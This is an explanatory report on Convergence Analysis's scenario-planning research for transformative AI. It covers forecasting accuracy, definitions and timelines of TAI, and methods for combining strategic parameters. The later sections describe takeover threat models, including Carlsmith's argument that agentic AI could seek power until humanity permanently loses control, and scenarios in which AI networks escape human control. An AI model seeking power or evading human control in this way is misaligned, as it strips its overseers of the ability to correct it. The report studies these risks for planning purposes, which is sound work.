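# Convergence Analysis on scenario planning for transformative AI and existential risk

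## Why Convergence Analysis turned from forecasts to scenarios

Convergence Analysis is a non-profit think tank that works on the risks of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes all of society significantly and irreversibly. Its main concern is existential risk (x-risk), which covers human extinction, permanent dystopia, or a future in which people permanently lose power over their own affairs. In 2024 its AI Clarity team began to study that risk through scenario planning, a group of methods for judging strategies across several plausible futures instead of one predicted future.

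The organisation started in 2017 as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. According to *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024), the pair published some work on existential risk strategy and advised a few outside groups until 2021, then spent two years preparing a proper institute. They launched it in March 2024 with a team of ten. One programme, AI Clarity, would research scenarios, and two others would analyse specific policy proposals and inform the public about AI.

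The team published its reasoning in instalments. Going by Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the main posts of that year ran in this order:

- February: Corin Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, makes the case for scenario planning and reviews its methods.
- March: Justin Bullock and Elliot McKernon, in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, take that case as given and argue that TAI is a good milestone to build scenarios around.
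- March: Zershaaneh Qureshi reviews predictions of when TAI will arrive.
- April: Katzke asks whether TAI will pursue goals of its own.
- May: Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024), in *AI Clarity*, set out the research agenda.
- May: the team examines a forecasting model from the research group Epoch.
- June: the team argues that AI governance needs "theories of victory", accounts of how humanity could avert catastrophe for good.
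- December: the team compares three global strategies across different scenarios.

The team uses "AI scenario" to mean a possible path of AI development and deployment, including changes in society as well as in the technology. It can be a year-by-year story or something as loose as "TAI arrives through a wide range of AI services". Researchers often specify a scenario by fixing the values of a few strategic parameters, a term that Katzke took from the governance scholar Matthijs Maas. These are the uncertain features of the world that determine which strategy would work best, such as the time until TAI or the difficulty of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Some are fixed facts, but others depend on who is planning. For example, a government may be able to create international safety standards, while a small charity can only plan around whether those standards exist.

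### The case against relying on forecasts

Anyone choosing between AI policies would like to know when powerful systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. Katzke doubts that AI experts or skilled forecasters can predict either.

For the experts, Katzke relies on a large survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave very different answers to many questions, so only a limited number of them could be near the truth. Their answers also shifted with the wording of the question. Averaging cancels errors that scatter in all directions, but it doesn't correct this framing effect, because a change of wording pushes many answers the same way. Grace and colleagues concluded that the experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

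Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but nobody has a record of other civilisations going through the arrival of TAI. Their results on nearer-term questions were not encouraging either. In 2019 Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, ran a tournament on AI progress, and a later analysis found that its forecasts only narrowly beat chance. This is weak evidence, though. Mühlbacher and Scoblic studied a different set of the site's AI questions and argued that Metaculus did better than that. Convergence Analysis gives a Brier score of 0.207 for the yes-or-no questions. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. Even so, Mühlbacher and Scoblic agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

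In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Working together might have made up for any lack of forecasting training among the experts or of AI knowledge among the superforecasters, and the participants had incentives to persuade one another. After months of debate, the experts still put the risk of extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did. Katzke concludes that even this sophisticated effort to pool knowledge left AI governance without the clarity it needs to choose between options.

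A commenter on Katzke's post found the deadlock much less puzzling. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, had reported that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the usual hype and would not look closely enough to change their minds. If so, the tournament is weak evidence of what well-informed forecasters could do. The objection is fair, but it does not help a planner much. The same commenter thought that good public forecasts could hardly go beyond extrapolating spending on computing power, hardware prices and the regular gains from larger models. The people best at predicting AI progress mostly worked at the leading labs, and much of what they knew was secret.

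### How forecasts of AI have fared since

Katzke made this case in early 2024, and many forecasts have since come due. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of its tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than the world got, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

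| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of existential risk, so a planner cannot use the results to decide whose extinction estimate to trust. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. This somewhat supports the commenter's modest method, although many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, for which trend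 extrapolation is hard to beat.

Since 2025 the Institute has run a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the forecasts of 339 experts. The experts still disagreed widely, and their disagreement accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Question wording also remained a problem, and the Institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error over a question that asked people to predict a later judgement instead of the event itself.

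The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. A confirmed solution would be consistent with the LEAP forecast, but other forecasts look worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054. In summer 2026, top forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

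Shorter-term forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked its panel for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

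Todd, who sits on the panel, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were the most accurate, but they slightly overestimated the pace, and what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

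Katzke's scepticism about forecasts has held up, but forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly erred by underestimating progress. A planner who knows this can partly correct for it, and has reason to take scenarios in which transformative AI arrives soon more seriously than the median expert does. Planners can't correct forecasts of existential risk this way, because there is no record of past errors to learn from.

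Forecasts have since become much easier to obtain. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though it had last collected the human predictions in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance. AI progress remains hard to forecast, however. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year.

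### Why scenarios still need odds

Katzke proposed scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, not a replacement for it. Planners wouldn't need probabilities if one strategy worked in every scenario, but most strategies will work in some and fail in others. Suppose a research programme will be useful only if TAI is at least 20 years away. Deciding whether to fund it requires at least a rough forecast of how likely that is. Working through the scenarios first helps planners find out which uncertainties change the choice of strategy, and so which ones are worth forecasting.

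The Forecasting Research Institute has since combined forecasts with scenarios. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Planners can use these estimates without having to decide how fast AI will progress.

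How much conditional forecasts help depends on whether experts agree more about what would follow from a development than about when it will happen. One reader of Katzke's post expected them to, since people with very different dates for human-level AI may share a picture of how the relevant trends connect. Katzke was doubtful. One published set of scenarios used 14 variables, so experts would have to agree on how the two variables in each of 91 pairs are related, and Katzke wanted data on whether conditional forecasts converge. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides such data for economics and supports Katzke's doubt. The experts in the study disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. AI forecasters may not resolve such disagreements soon. Alexander reports that they did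 significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year ago.

### The research agenda

Bullock and colleagues divided the work into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies. To explore scenarios, the team would trace pathways to existential catastrophe, collect scenarios that others had proposed, identify the parameters on which these differ, and combine the parameters into new scenarios. To evaluate strategies, it would gather existing proposals for AI safety and governance, judge how each performs across the scenarios, and recommend those that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios. That last goal is ambitious, because Katzke expected most strategies to work only in some scenarios. The team gave priority to scenarios in which TAI arrives within about ten years, because society would have little time to prepare.

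The agenda also lists ways the research could do harm. A detailed account of how TAI might arrive could help developers find a faster route, and publicity about the power of advanced AI could attract investment and increase competition. Bullock and colleagues proposed to keep reviewing the effects of their work, to present risks alongside benefits, and to publish general insights instead of specific technical details. A team that studies short timelines will find it hard to separate those insights from the details. In February 2025, Convergence published a 171-page report on seven plausible paths to TAI by 2035.

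### The organisation since its 2024 review

In its March 2025 impact review, Convergence Analysis reported 20 articles for the previous year and a network of more than 30 scenario researchers. It had also hosted Threshold 2030, a conference at which 25 economists, policy experts and forecasters examined the economic effects of near-term TAI. In the same review, the organisation warned that its funding would run out in June 2025 and asked for $440,000 to continue to the end of the year. There appears to be no later public statement on whether it raised the money or is still active.

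Convergence's largest project for 2025 was the AGI Social Contract, a set of proposals for the economy after human-level AI. Cheng, formerly Convergence's AI governance lead, now leads that project and is director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that aims for everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. Bullock contributed to the project's essay series, but the introductory essay, *Forging a new AGI social contract*, gives his affiliation as ARI, not Convergence. Other groups have used the scenario work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, consulted Convergence's scenario programme while drafting its own AI scenarios and took part in the researchers' network.

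## Choosing transformative AI as the milestone, and dating it

Planners need a common event to build scenarios about advanced AI around, and the AI Clarity team chose the arrival of transformative AI (TAI). In their March 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, Bullock and McKernon say they like the term because it covers a wide range of systems, has a clear definition in the literature, and emphasises AI's effects on society. It also doesn't depend on any one form of AI, so planners need not guess whether the decisive system will be a single general agent or a collection of specialised programs. The date of TAI's arrival matters because a century would leave plenty of time for research, while with only two years, preventing a disaster may take drastic action worldwide.

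### Definitions of TAI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined TAI as future AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2021 he described it more loosely as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Epoch keeps the comparison with the industrial revolution, but defines TAI by the effect it would have if people deployed it widely.

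In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the earlier definitions ambiguous because nobody had specified what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would involve. They define transformative AI as any AI with the "potential to lead to practically irreversible change" across most important parts of life and society. A change is practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

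Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of the literature found four ways to define advanced AI: by its form, by the pathway that leads to it, by its effects on society, or by its critical capabilities. Bullock and McKernon define transformative AI by its effects, as "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", and use the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks.

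This wording is easier to satisfy than the benchmarks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate three levels of change: an irreversible effect on one important domain, as nuclear weapons had on warfare; the broad effect of a technology such as electricity; and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Electricity has altered all of society, and removing it now would probably kill a great many people, so it seems to meet Bullock and McKernon's definition. But it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did. Planners who take the definition literally should therefore expect TAI sooner than those who use the benchmarks.

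Bullock and McKernon give four examples of how AI could transform society without superintelligence or a very advanced form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks:

- AI automates a large share of current tasks, causing mass unemployment and perhaps economic chaos.
- Specialised AI revolutionises the production and distribution of energy, which ends scarcity and poverty.
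- A totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and keep an extremely stable dystopian regime in power.
- A malicious actor uses advanced AI to create and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone.

The examples only illustrate how much the term covers. Bullock and McKernon do not propose axes or a scenario grid.

### Task automation as the indicator

Bullock and McKernon suggest judging whether TAI has arrived by how many tasks AI has automated. They expect AI to transform society as new tools did in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, by changing which tasks are worth a person's time. They find support in two works that don't use the term TAI.

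One is Garfinkel's *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), a chapter in a handbook that Bullock edited. Garfinkel argues that AI is becoming a general purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and would be a revolutionary one if it replaced human labour in most domains. Bullock and McKernon quote his benchmark as "near-complete automation".

The other comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rank AI systems by comparing them with people:

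| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system qualifies for a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots at level 1, although the chatbots were already competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays. Morris and colleagues thought competent AGI might bring rapid social change, and Bullock and McKernon take competent AGI as a plausible threshold for TAI.

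Other researchers have drawn the line elsewhere. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counts AI as transformative once it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. The proposals compare as follows:

| Source | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Near-complete automation | Share of work |
| Many surveys of experts and the public | AI as good as people at 80–100% of tasks | Share of tasks AI could do |
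| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | At least 50% of economically useful work | Share of work |
| Morris and colleagues | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Quality of performance |
| Bullock and McKernon | "A large fraction of current tasks" | Share of tasks automated |

Years could pass between the threshold of AI doing half of all work and that of AI doing nearly all of it. Bullock and McKernon's own threshold has no number, so two planners could agree on every fact about the economy and still disagree about whether TAI had arrived.

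DeepMind's level also measures capability rather than deployment. Bullock and McKernon write that it "implies significant task automation", but Morris and colleagues deliberately leave deployment out, because legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. Morris and colleagues also match OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, to the Exceptional level, two levels above Competent. Cheap AI of average skill could still take over a lot of work, but the framework does not imply that it would.

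Automation is also a poor guide to some of the dangers. The virus in Bullock and McKernon's last example could kill nearly everyone while people still did most work, and anyone watching only automation rates would get no warning. Those rates are suited to tracking economic transformation, but planners concerned with weapons or dictatorship also need to watch other things.

Another drawback of defining transformative AI by its effects is that nobody can confirm that AI has caused irreversible change until the change has happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this by requiring only that AI have the potential to cause such change. Convergence's later work on timelines similarly counts AI as transformative once it is capable of transforming society. Someone then has to judge what an unused system could do, but planners who want to act before the transformation have little choice.

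### How long transformation might take

Bullock and McKernon stress that TAI will take time to transform society after a laboratory finishes it. The developer has to test and release the system, other companies build applications on it, and people gradually change how they work. Garfinkel concludes that general purpose technologies usually change society very gradually and unevenly, because of various frictions and barriers. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) draws the same lesson from steam, electricity and computing, whose full effects required a broad reorganisation of the economy.

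Bullock and McKernon think the delay could be shorter this time, partly because people adopt new technology faster than they used to. Their example is ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Their other reason is that TAI might take the form of AGI agents that act on their own goals. Such agents would not have to wait for anyone to adopt them, and the pace of change would depend on their goals and abilities.

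The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Bullock and McKernon themselves distinguish adopting a technology from making it the normal way to do a task. Millions of people can try a chatbot within weeks, but a hospital or a factory takes much longer to reorganise its work around one.

### How close AI had come by late 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, and models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in 2026 that coding agents had progressed faster than it expected. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September, according to Infobae's October 2026 report on the company's securities filing.

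Measured output shows no comparable jump. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI took over a fifth of the hours people work in those businesses and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 25%. Growth over the year was far below that, so TAI has probably not arrived by Bullock and McKernon's definition.

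The figure is much weaker evidence of what AI could do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that new general purpose technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary innovations. We would therefore also expect low growth if AI were already very capable but businesses had not yet reorganised around it. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of such a delay among 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, compared with 25% whose backlog had shrunk. Faster work at one stage of research had moved the bottleneck to later stages, such as testing.

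It is also hard to tell whether AI has reached DeepMind's Competent level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and propose comparing AI on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They judge existing benchmarks insufficient because there are large gaps in the tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and because many good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. A high score in mathematics or coding therefore does not show that a system is competent at most cognitive tasks.

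### The 2024 review of timelines

*Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024), by Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, reviews predictions of when TAI will arrive. It covers expert and public surveys, forecasting tournaments, statements by well-known researchers and executives, and two quantitative models. Few of the forecasters used the term TAI. Qureshi included predictions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence because she considered any of these to be transformative or very close to it.

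Most recent median predictions put TAI 10 to 40 years away. The table shows some of them, from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, Metaculus, the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the models of Ajeya Cotra and Epoch.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
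| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2023 | AGI | 2041 |
| Metaculus | February 2024 | AGI | 2031 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AGI, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| Cotra's model | 2020 | TAI | 2052 |
| Epoch's model | 2023 | TAI | 2033 |

Both models estimate how much computation it would take to train TAI, and then when developers will be able to afford it. Cotra weighed six estimates of the requirement based on biology, ranging from the computation a child's brain performs while growing up (about 10<sup>24</sup> operations) to that of human evolution (about 10<sup>41</sup>). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that machines use computation so differently from brains that we can learn little from the comparison.

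Epoch instead used scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. It estimated how much training a model would need before even an ideal judge could not distinguish its scientific papers from human ones over the length of a typical paper. This method avoids the doubtful biology but extrapolates a long way, and Epoch acknowledged that current scaling laws imply false things about existing language models.

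Timelines had shortened sharply since 2022, but Qureshi was unsure this was a long-term trend, because a 2012–2013 survey had given a median of 2040, earlier than the 2023 survey's. The framing effect Katzke had warned about was also large here. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, the median date was more than 60 years later.

Broad agreement among forecasters doesn't prove much either. They may have copied one another, and Yudkowsky pointed to "Platt's Law", the observation that for decades people have been predicting advanced AI about 30 years in the future. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, however, predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029, and he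 still predicted this in 2024.

Qureshi concluded that short timelines had enough support to deserve serious preparation, and she thought it wise to give them extra weight despite the uncertainty. A commenter on *Timelines to Transformative AI* asked about social and political feedback, such as a surge of investment after an impressive new model or strict regulation after an accident, and Qureshi agreed that this would be valuable to consider.

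### Seven routes to TAI by 2035

Qureshi took up some of that feedback in Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (2025), which examines how TAI could arrive within ten years, focusing on two mechanisms.

The first is compute scaling, in which developers train AI with more and more computing power. It leads to TAI by 2035 if capabilities keep improving with computing power and the supply of it grows fast enough. Sceptics expect shortages of good training data, electricity, chips or investment to hinder scaling, and some doubt that language models can become general enough without new algorithms.

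The second is recursive improvement, in which progress in AI makes further progress easier. Qureshi calls it direct when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and indirect when the feedback runs through society, for example when profits from AI pay for more computing power. Sceptics reply that each improvement will be harder to find than the one before. Qureshi accepts that this may rule out runaway growth, but notes that short timelines don't require runaway growth. It might be enough for AI systems doing research to keep progress going at its current pace.

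She combines the mechanisms into five scenarios and adds two that rely on a new approach to AI:

- **Straight Path:** compute scaling continues without serious trouble and is enough to produce TAI.
- **Rising Tide:** scaling hits a bottleneck, but investment and other indirect feedback overcome it.
- **New Spark:** scaling stalls, and AI systems that do AI research keep progress at its current pace. TAI is near enough for this to suffice.
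- **New Engine:** scaling stalls, but AI research by AI is strong enough to speed progress up, so TAI arrives even if it was far away.
- **Dual Engine:** scaling continues, and AI research by AI accelerates progress further.
- **LLM Hybrid:** developers combine language models with symbolic reasoning or new learning methods.
- **Intelligent Network:** many narrow systems work together and are transformative as a group.

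Qureshi argues for TAI by 2035 on the grounds that it could be reached by several routes, so if one fails another may still succeed, and that these routes fit quite different assumptions about how AI works. She does not say which scenario is most likely. One reader asked whether seven "plausible" scenarios together make a "likely" one. Qureshi agreed that numbers would help, and said she had tried to build a simple model but found it wildly sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

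The first five scenarios come from a single decision tree, and dividing a possibility into more branches does not make it more probable. Having many routes to TAI supports short timelines only to the extent that the routes can fail independently, and a shortage of chips or money could delay several of them at once. The report makes a good case that TAI by 2035 is possible, but it gives planners no way to tell whether the chance is 20% or 80%.

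Later evidence makes the scenarios with AI-driven research more credible. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show how much faster the research went as a result.

### Expert timelines in late 2026

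The term "short timeline" has come to mean a shorter period. Qureshi provisionally used 15 years in 2024 and ten in 2025, while Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* uses the phrase for fully automated AI research by the end of 2027. Forecasting models also give earlier dates than before. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that AI will be capable of automating the whole economy by around 2030, compared with about 2040 in the model's 2023 version. Much of the change comes from data showing that the inputs to AI had grown five times as fast as the model assumed.

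Individual views still differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel also published that November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

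Part of this gap comes from the choice of milestone. AI could match every expert years before it automated all work. Even if Erdil is right, AI would count as transformative well before 2040 by most of the definitions above.

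## Choosing the uncertainties and building the scenarios

Once planners have chosen the arrival of TAI as their milestone, they have to decide which uncertainties around it to vary. Each one they add captures more of what could matter but multiplies the number of scenarios. In his February 2024 review for Convergence Analysis, Katzke compares methods that use between one and 26 strategic parameters.

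### One to five parameters

Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) gives economic policymakers three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years, and AGI in five years. He thought each had more than a 10% chance and advised governments to test their economic and financial policies against all three. With so few scenarios, he could run every one through an economic model. Wages rise at first in all three, but in the two AGI scenarios they collapse as AI comes close to doing all human work, while output grows much faster than before.

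Besides timing, the scenarios differ on a second uncertainty, which is whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can handle. Business as usual assumes that people can always move on to more complex work that machines can't yet do. The AGI scenarios assume that the limit exists and that AI will reach it.

A single parameter can also stop being the most important one. Korinek warned that regulation, chip shortages and slow-moving organisations could delay the use of AGI, but he did not include such a delay among his scenarios. In December 2025 he helped organise an IMF workshop whose scenarios assumed rapid technical progress and varied only how fast AI spreads through the economy. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop's two scenarios, one with slow and uneven adoption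 and one with rapid adoption and early job losses.

One parameter works well for an organisation that wants to know how its own plan would turn out. Katzke's example is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic wanted to develop techniques for making AI safer and ways of measuring how safe it is. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques help developers build beneficial systems and the measurements confirm that these are safe. In the pessimistic scenario, the techniques fail and the measurements help convince others that the problem can't be solved.

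Crossing Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty gives a grid of nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time. The grid can show how the two parameters interact. A planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because that leaves more time for safety research. But if safety turns out to be easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and the planner might want it sooner. However, the nine scenarios cover only timing and safety, and leave out who builds the AI and how governments respond.

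Hua and Belfield included some of these other uncertainties when they studied whether EU competition law would still work as AI develops. They used five parameters:

- the most important input to AI progress: algorithms, computing power or data (3 values)
- the speed of development (3 values)
- the capability of AI systems (3 values)
- the number of leading developers (3 values)
- whether these are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate (6 values)

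This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Katzke suggests that people can reason through scenarios directly with up to around four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take. Hua and Belfield instead judged the law against each value of each parameter separately, which reduces the 486 cases to 18. That is manageable for a single area of policy, but it misses the effects of combinations. For example, a law might work if development is very fast or if a single company dominates, but not if both happen at once.

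### Fourteen and 26 parameters

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, use 14 parameters, including the timeline, the region that leads in AI and the strength of international governance. Four of them have four possible values and ten have three, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup> = 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper counts 47 values in total, but these add up to 46.)

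To get from 15 million combinations to four scenarios, Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis, a method that compares every value with every other and discards pairs that don't fit together. They proceeded as follows:

1. They asked experts to score each value for its likelihood and its impact, and received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact.
2. They paired the values, removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, and averaged the scores of the 1,120 pairs that remained. For example, AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair got 0.53.
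3. They used a clustering algorithm to sort pairs with similar scores into four groups, and wrote a story for each group.

| Scenario | Advanced AI arrives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward, AI stays weak and widely distributed, and misuse is the main danger |
| Accelerating Change | 2042–2062 | Technology giants gain power over states, and AI changes society faster than institutions can manage |
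| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 2042–2062 | Many limited systems become powerful by working together, and people may lose control of the network |
| Emergence | Before 2042 | An arms race leads to a sudden jump in capability outside the West, with a risk of power-seeking AI |

The method can handle a broad subject with many parameters, but averaging the scores doesn't show whether two developments usually occur together or rule each other out. Kilian and colleagues told the experts to rate each value independently, then looked for links in the correlations between scores. Their groups therefore mostly contain developments with similar scores, which may not form a coherent future. In the Accelerating Change scenario, for example, safety standards and governance are fairly good despite intense geopolitical competition, a combination that Kilian and colleagues call less intuitive.

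Katzke also objects that scenarios built from expert forecasts can predict the future only as well as those forecasts do. A commenter on his post replied that such scenarios can do better than the forecasts if experts agree on how developments are linked. For example, experts may agree that AGI is plausible in five to ten years if current trends continue and no new approach is needed, but that it could arrive anywhere from 2040 to 2100 if language models can't be scaled up to AGI. A scenario built on such links is a coherent hypothesis, and planners can decide later how likely it is. Katzke accepted this in principle but doubted that experts agree on enough of the 91 pairwise links among the 14 parameters.

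The commenter's argument defends scenarios built on links that experts accept well, but it gives these four little support, because nobody asked the experts about the links. The timing of the scenarios also supports Katzke. The experts rated 20 to 40 years as the most likely timeline, and three of the four scenarios put advanced AI after 2042. Even Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is earlier, at 2040.

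Some evidence suggests that experts also disagree about the links themselves, at least for existential risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, experts worried about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. This gives planners little reason to assume that experts agree on how AI risk develops, though events before 2030 may be too early to provide much evidence about 2100.

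In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Clarke and colleagues built their model mainly around the links between parameters. They mapped 26 parameters, each with a smaller model of its own, and showed how these affect one another and the probability of existential catastrophe. With such a map, planners can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects through to the risk, so they don't have to list scenarios and work out the risk in each.

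A causal map suits questions about AI risk as a whole, but it is useful only if a great deal of it is right, and a missing or mistaken link can distort everything that depends on it. Katzke doubts that a simple diagram of causes can capture something so complex and unprecedented, and points out that safety engineers have moved away from cause-and-effect models for similar reasons. He recommends starting with the simpler methods.

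### Will TAI be an agent, and will it seek power?

The AI Clarity team mostly followed this advice. Qureshi took most of her seven short-timeline scenarios from a single decision tree, and one of the team's grids crosses timelines with alignment difficulty. In April 2024, Katzke published a 2×2 grid for Convergence Analysis based on whether TAI will be an agent by default and whether it will seek power by default.

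The questions come from an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He describes how AI systems that make plans and understand the world could seek power in ways their developers didn't intend, until humanity has permanently lost control. Katzke simplifies this to two claims, that TAI will be agentic and that agentic TAI will seek power. Depending on which of them are true, he suggests four strategies:

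| | Power-seeking by default | No power-seeking by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency by default** | **Scenario 1:** Catastrophe is the default outcome, so avoid building TAI. | **Scenario 3:** Give priority to other threats, and perhaps learn to treat AI systems as peers. |
| **No agency by default** | **Scenario 2:** Don't build agents, and quickly develop defences in case someone else does. | **Scenario 4:** Treat AI as a tool, and give priority to threats such as misuse. |

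Scenario 2 needs defences because a single developer could cause a catastrophe by building one superintelligent agent. In Scenario 3, people might owe AI agents moral consideration if agency contributes to moral status.

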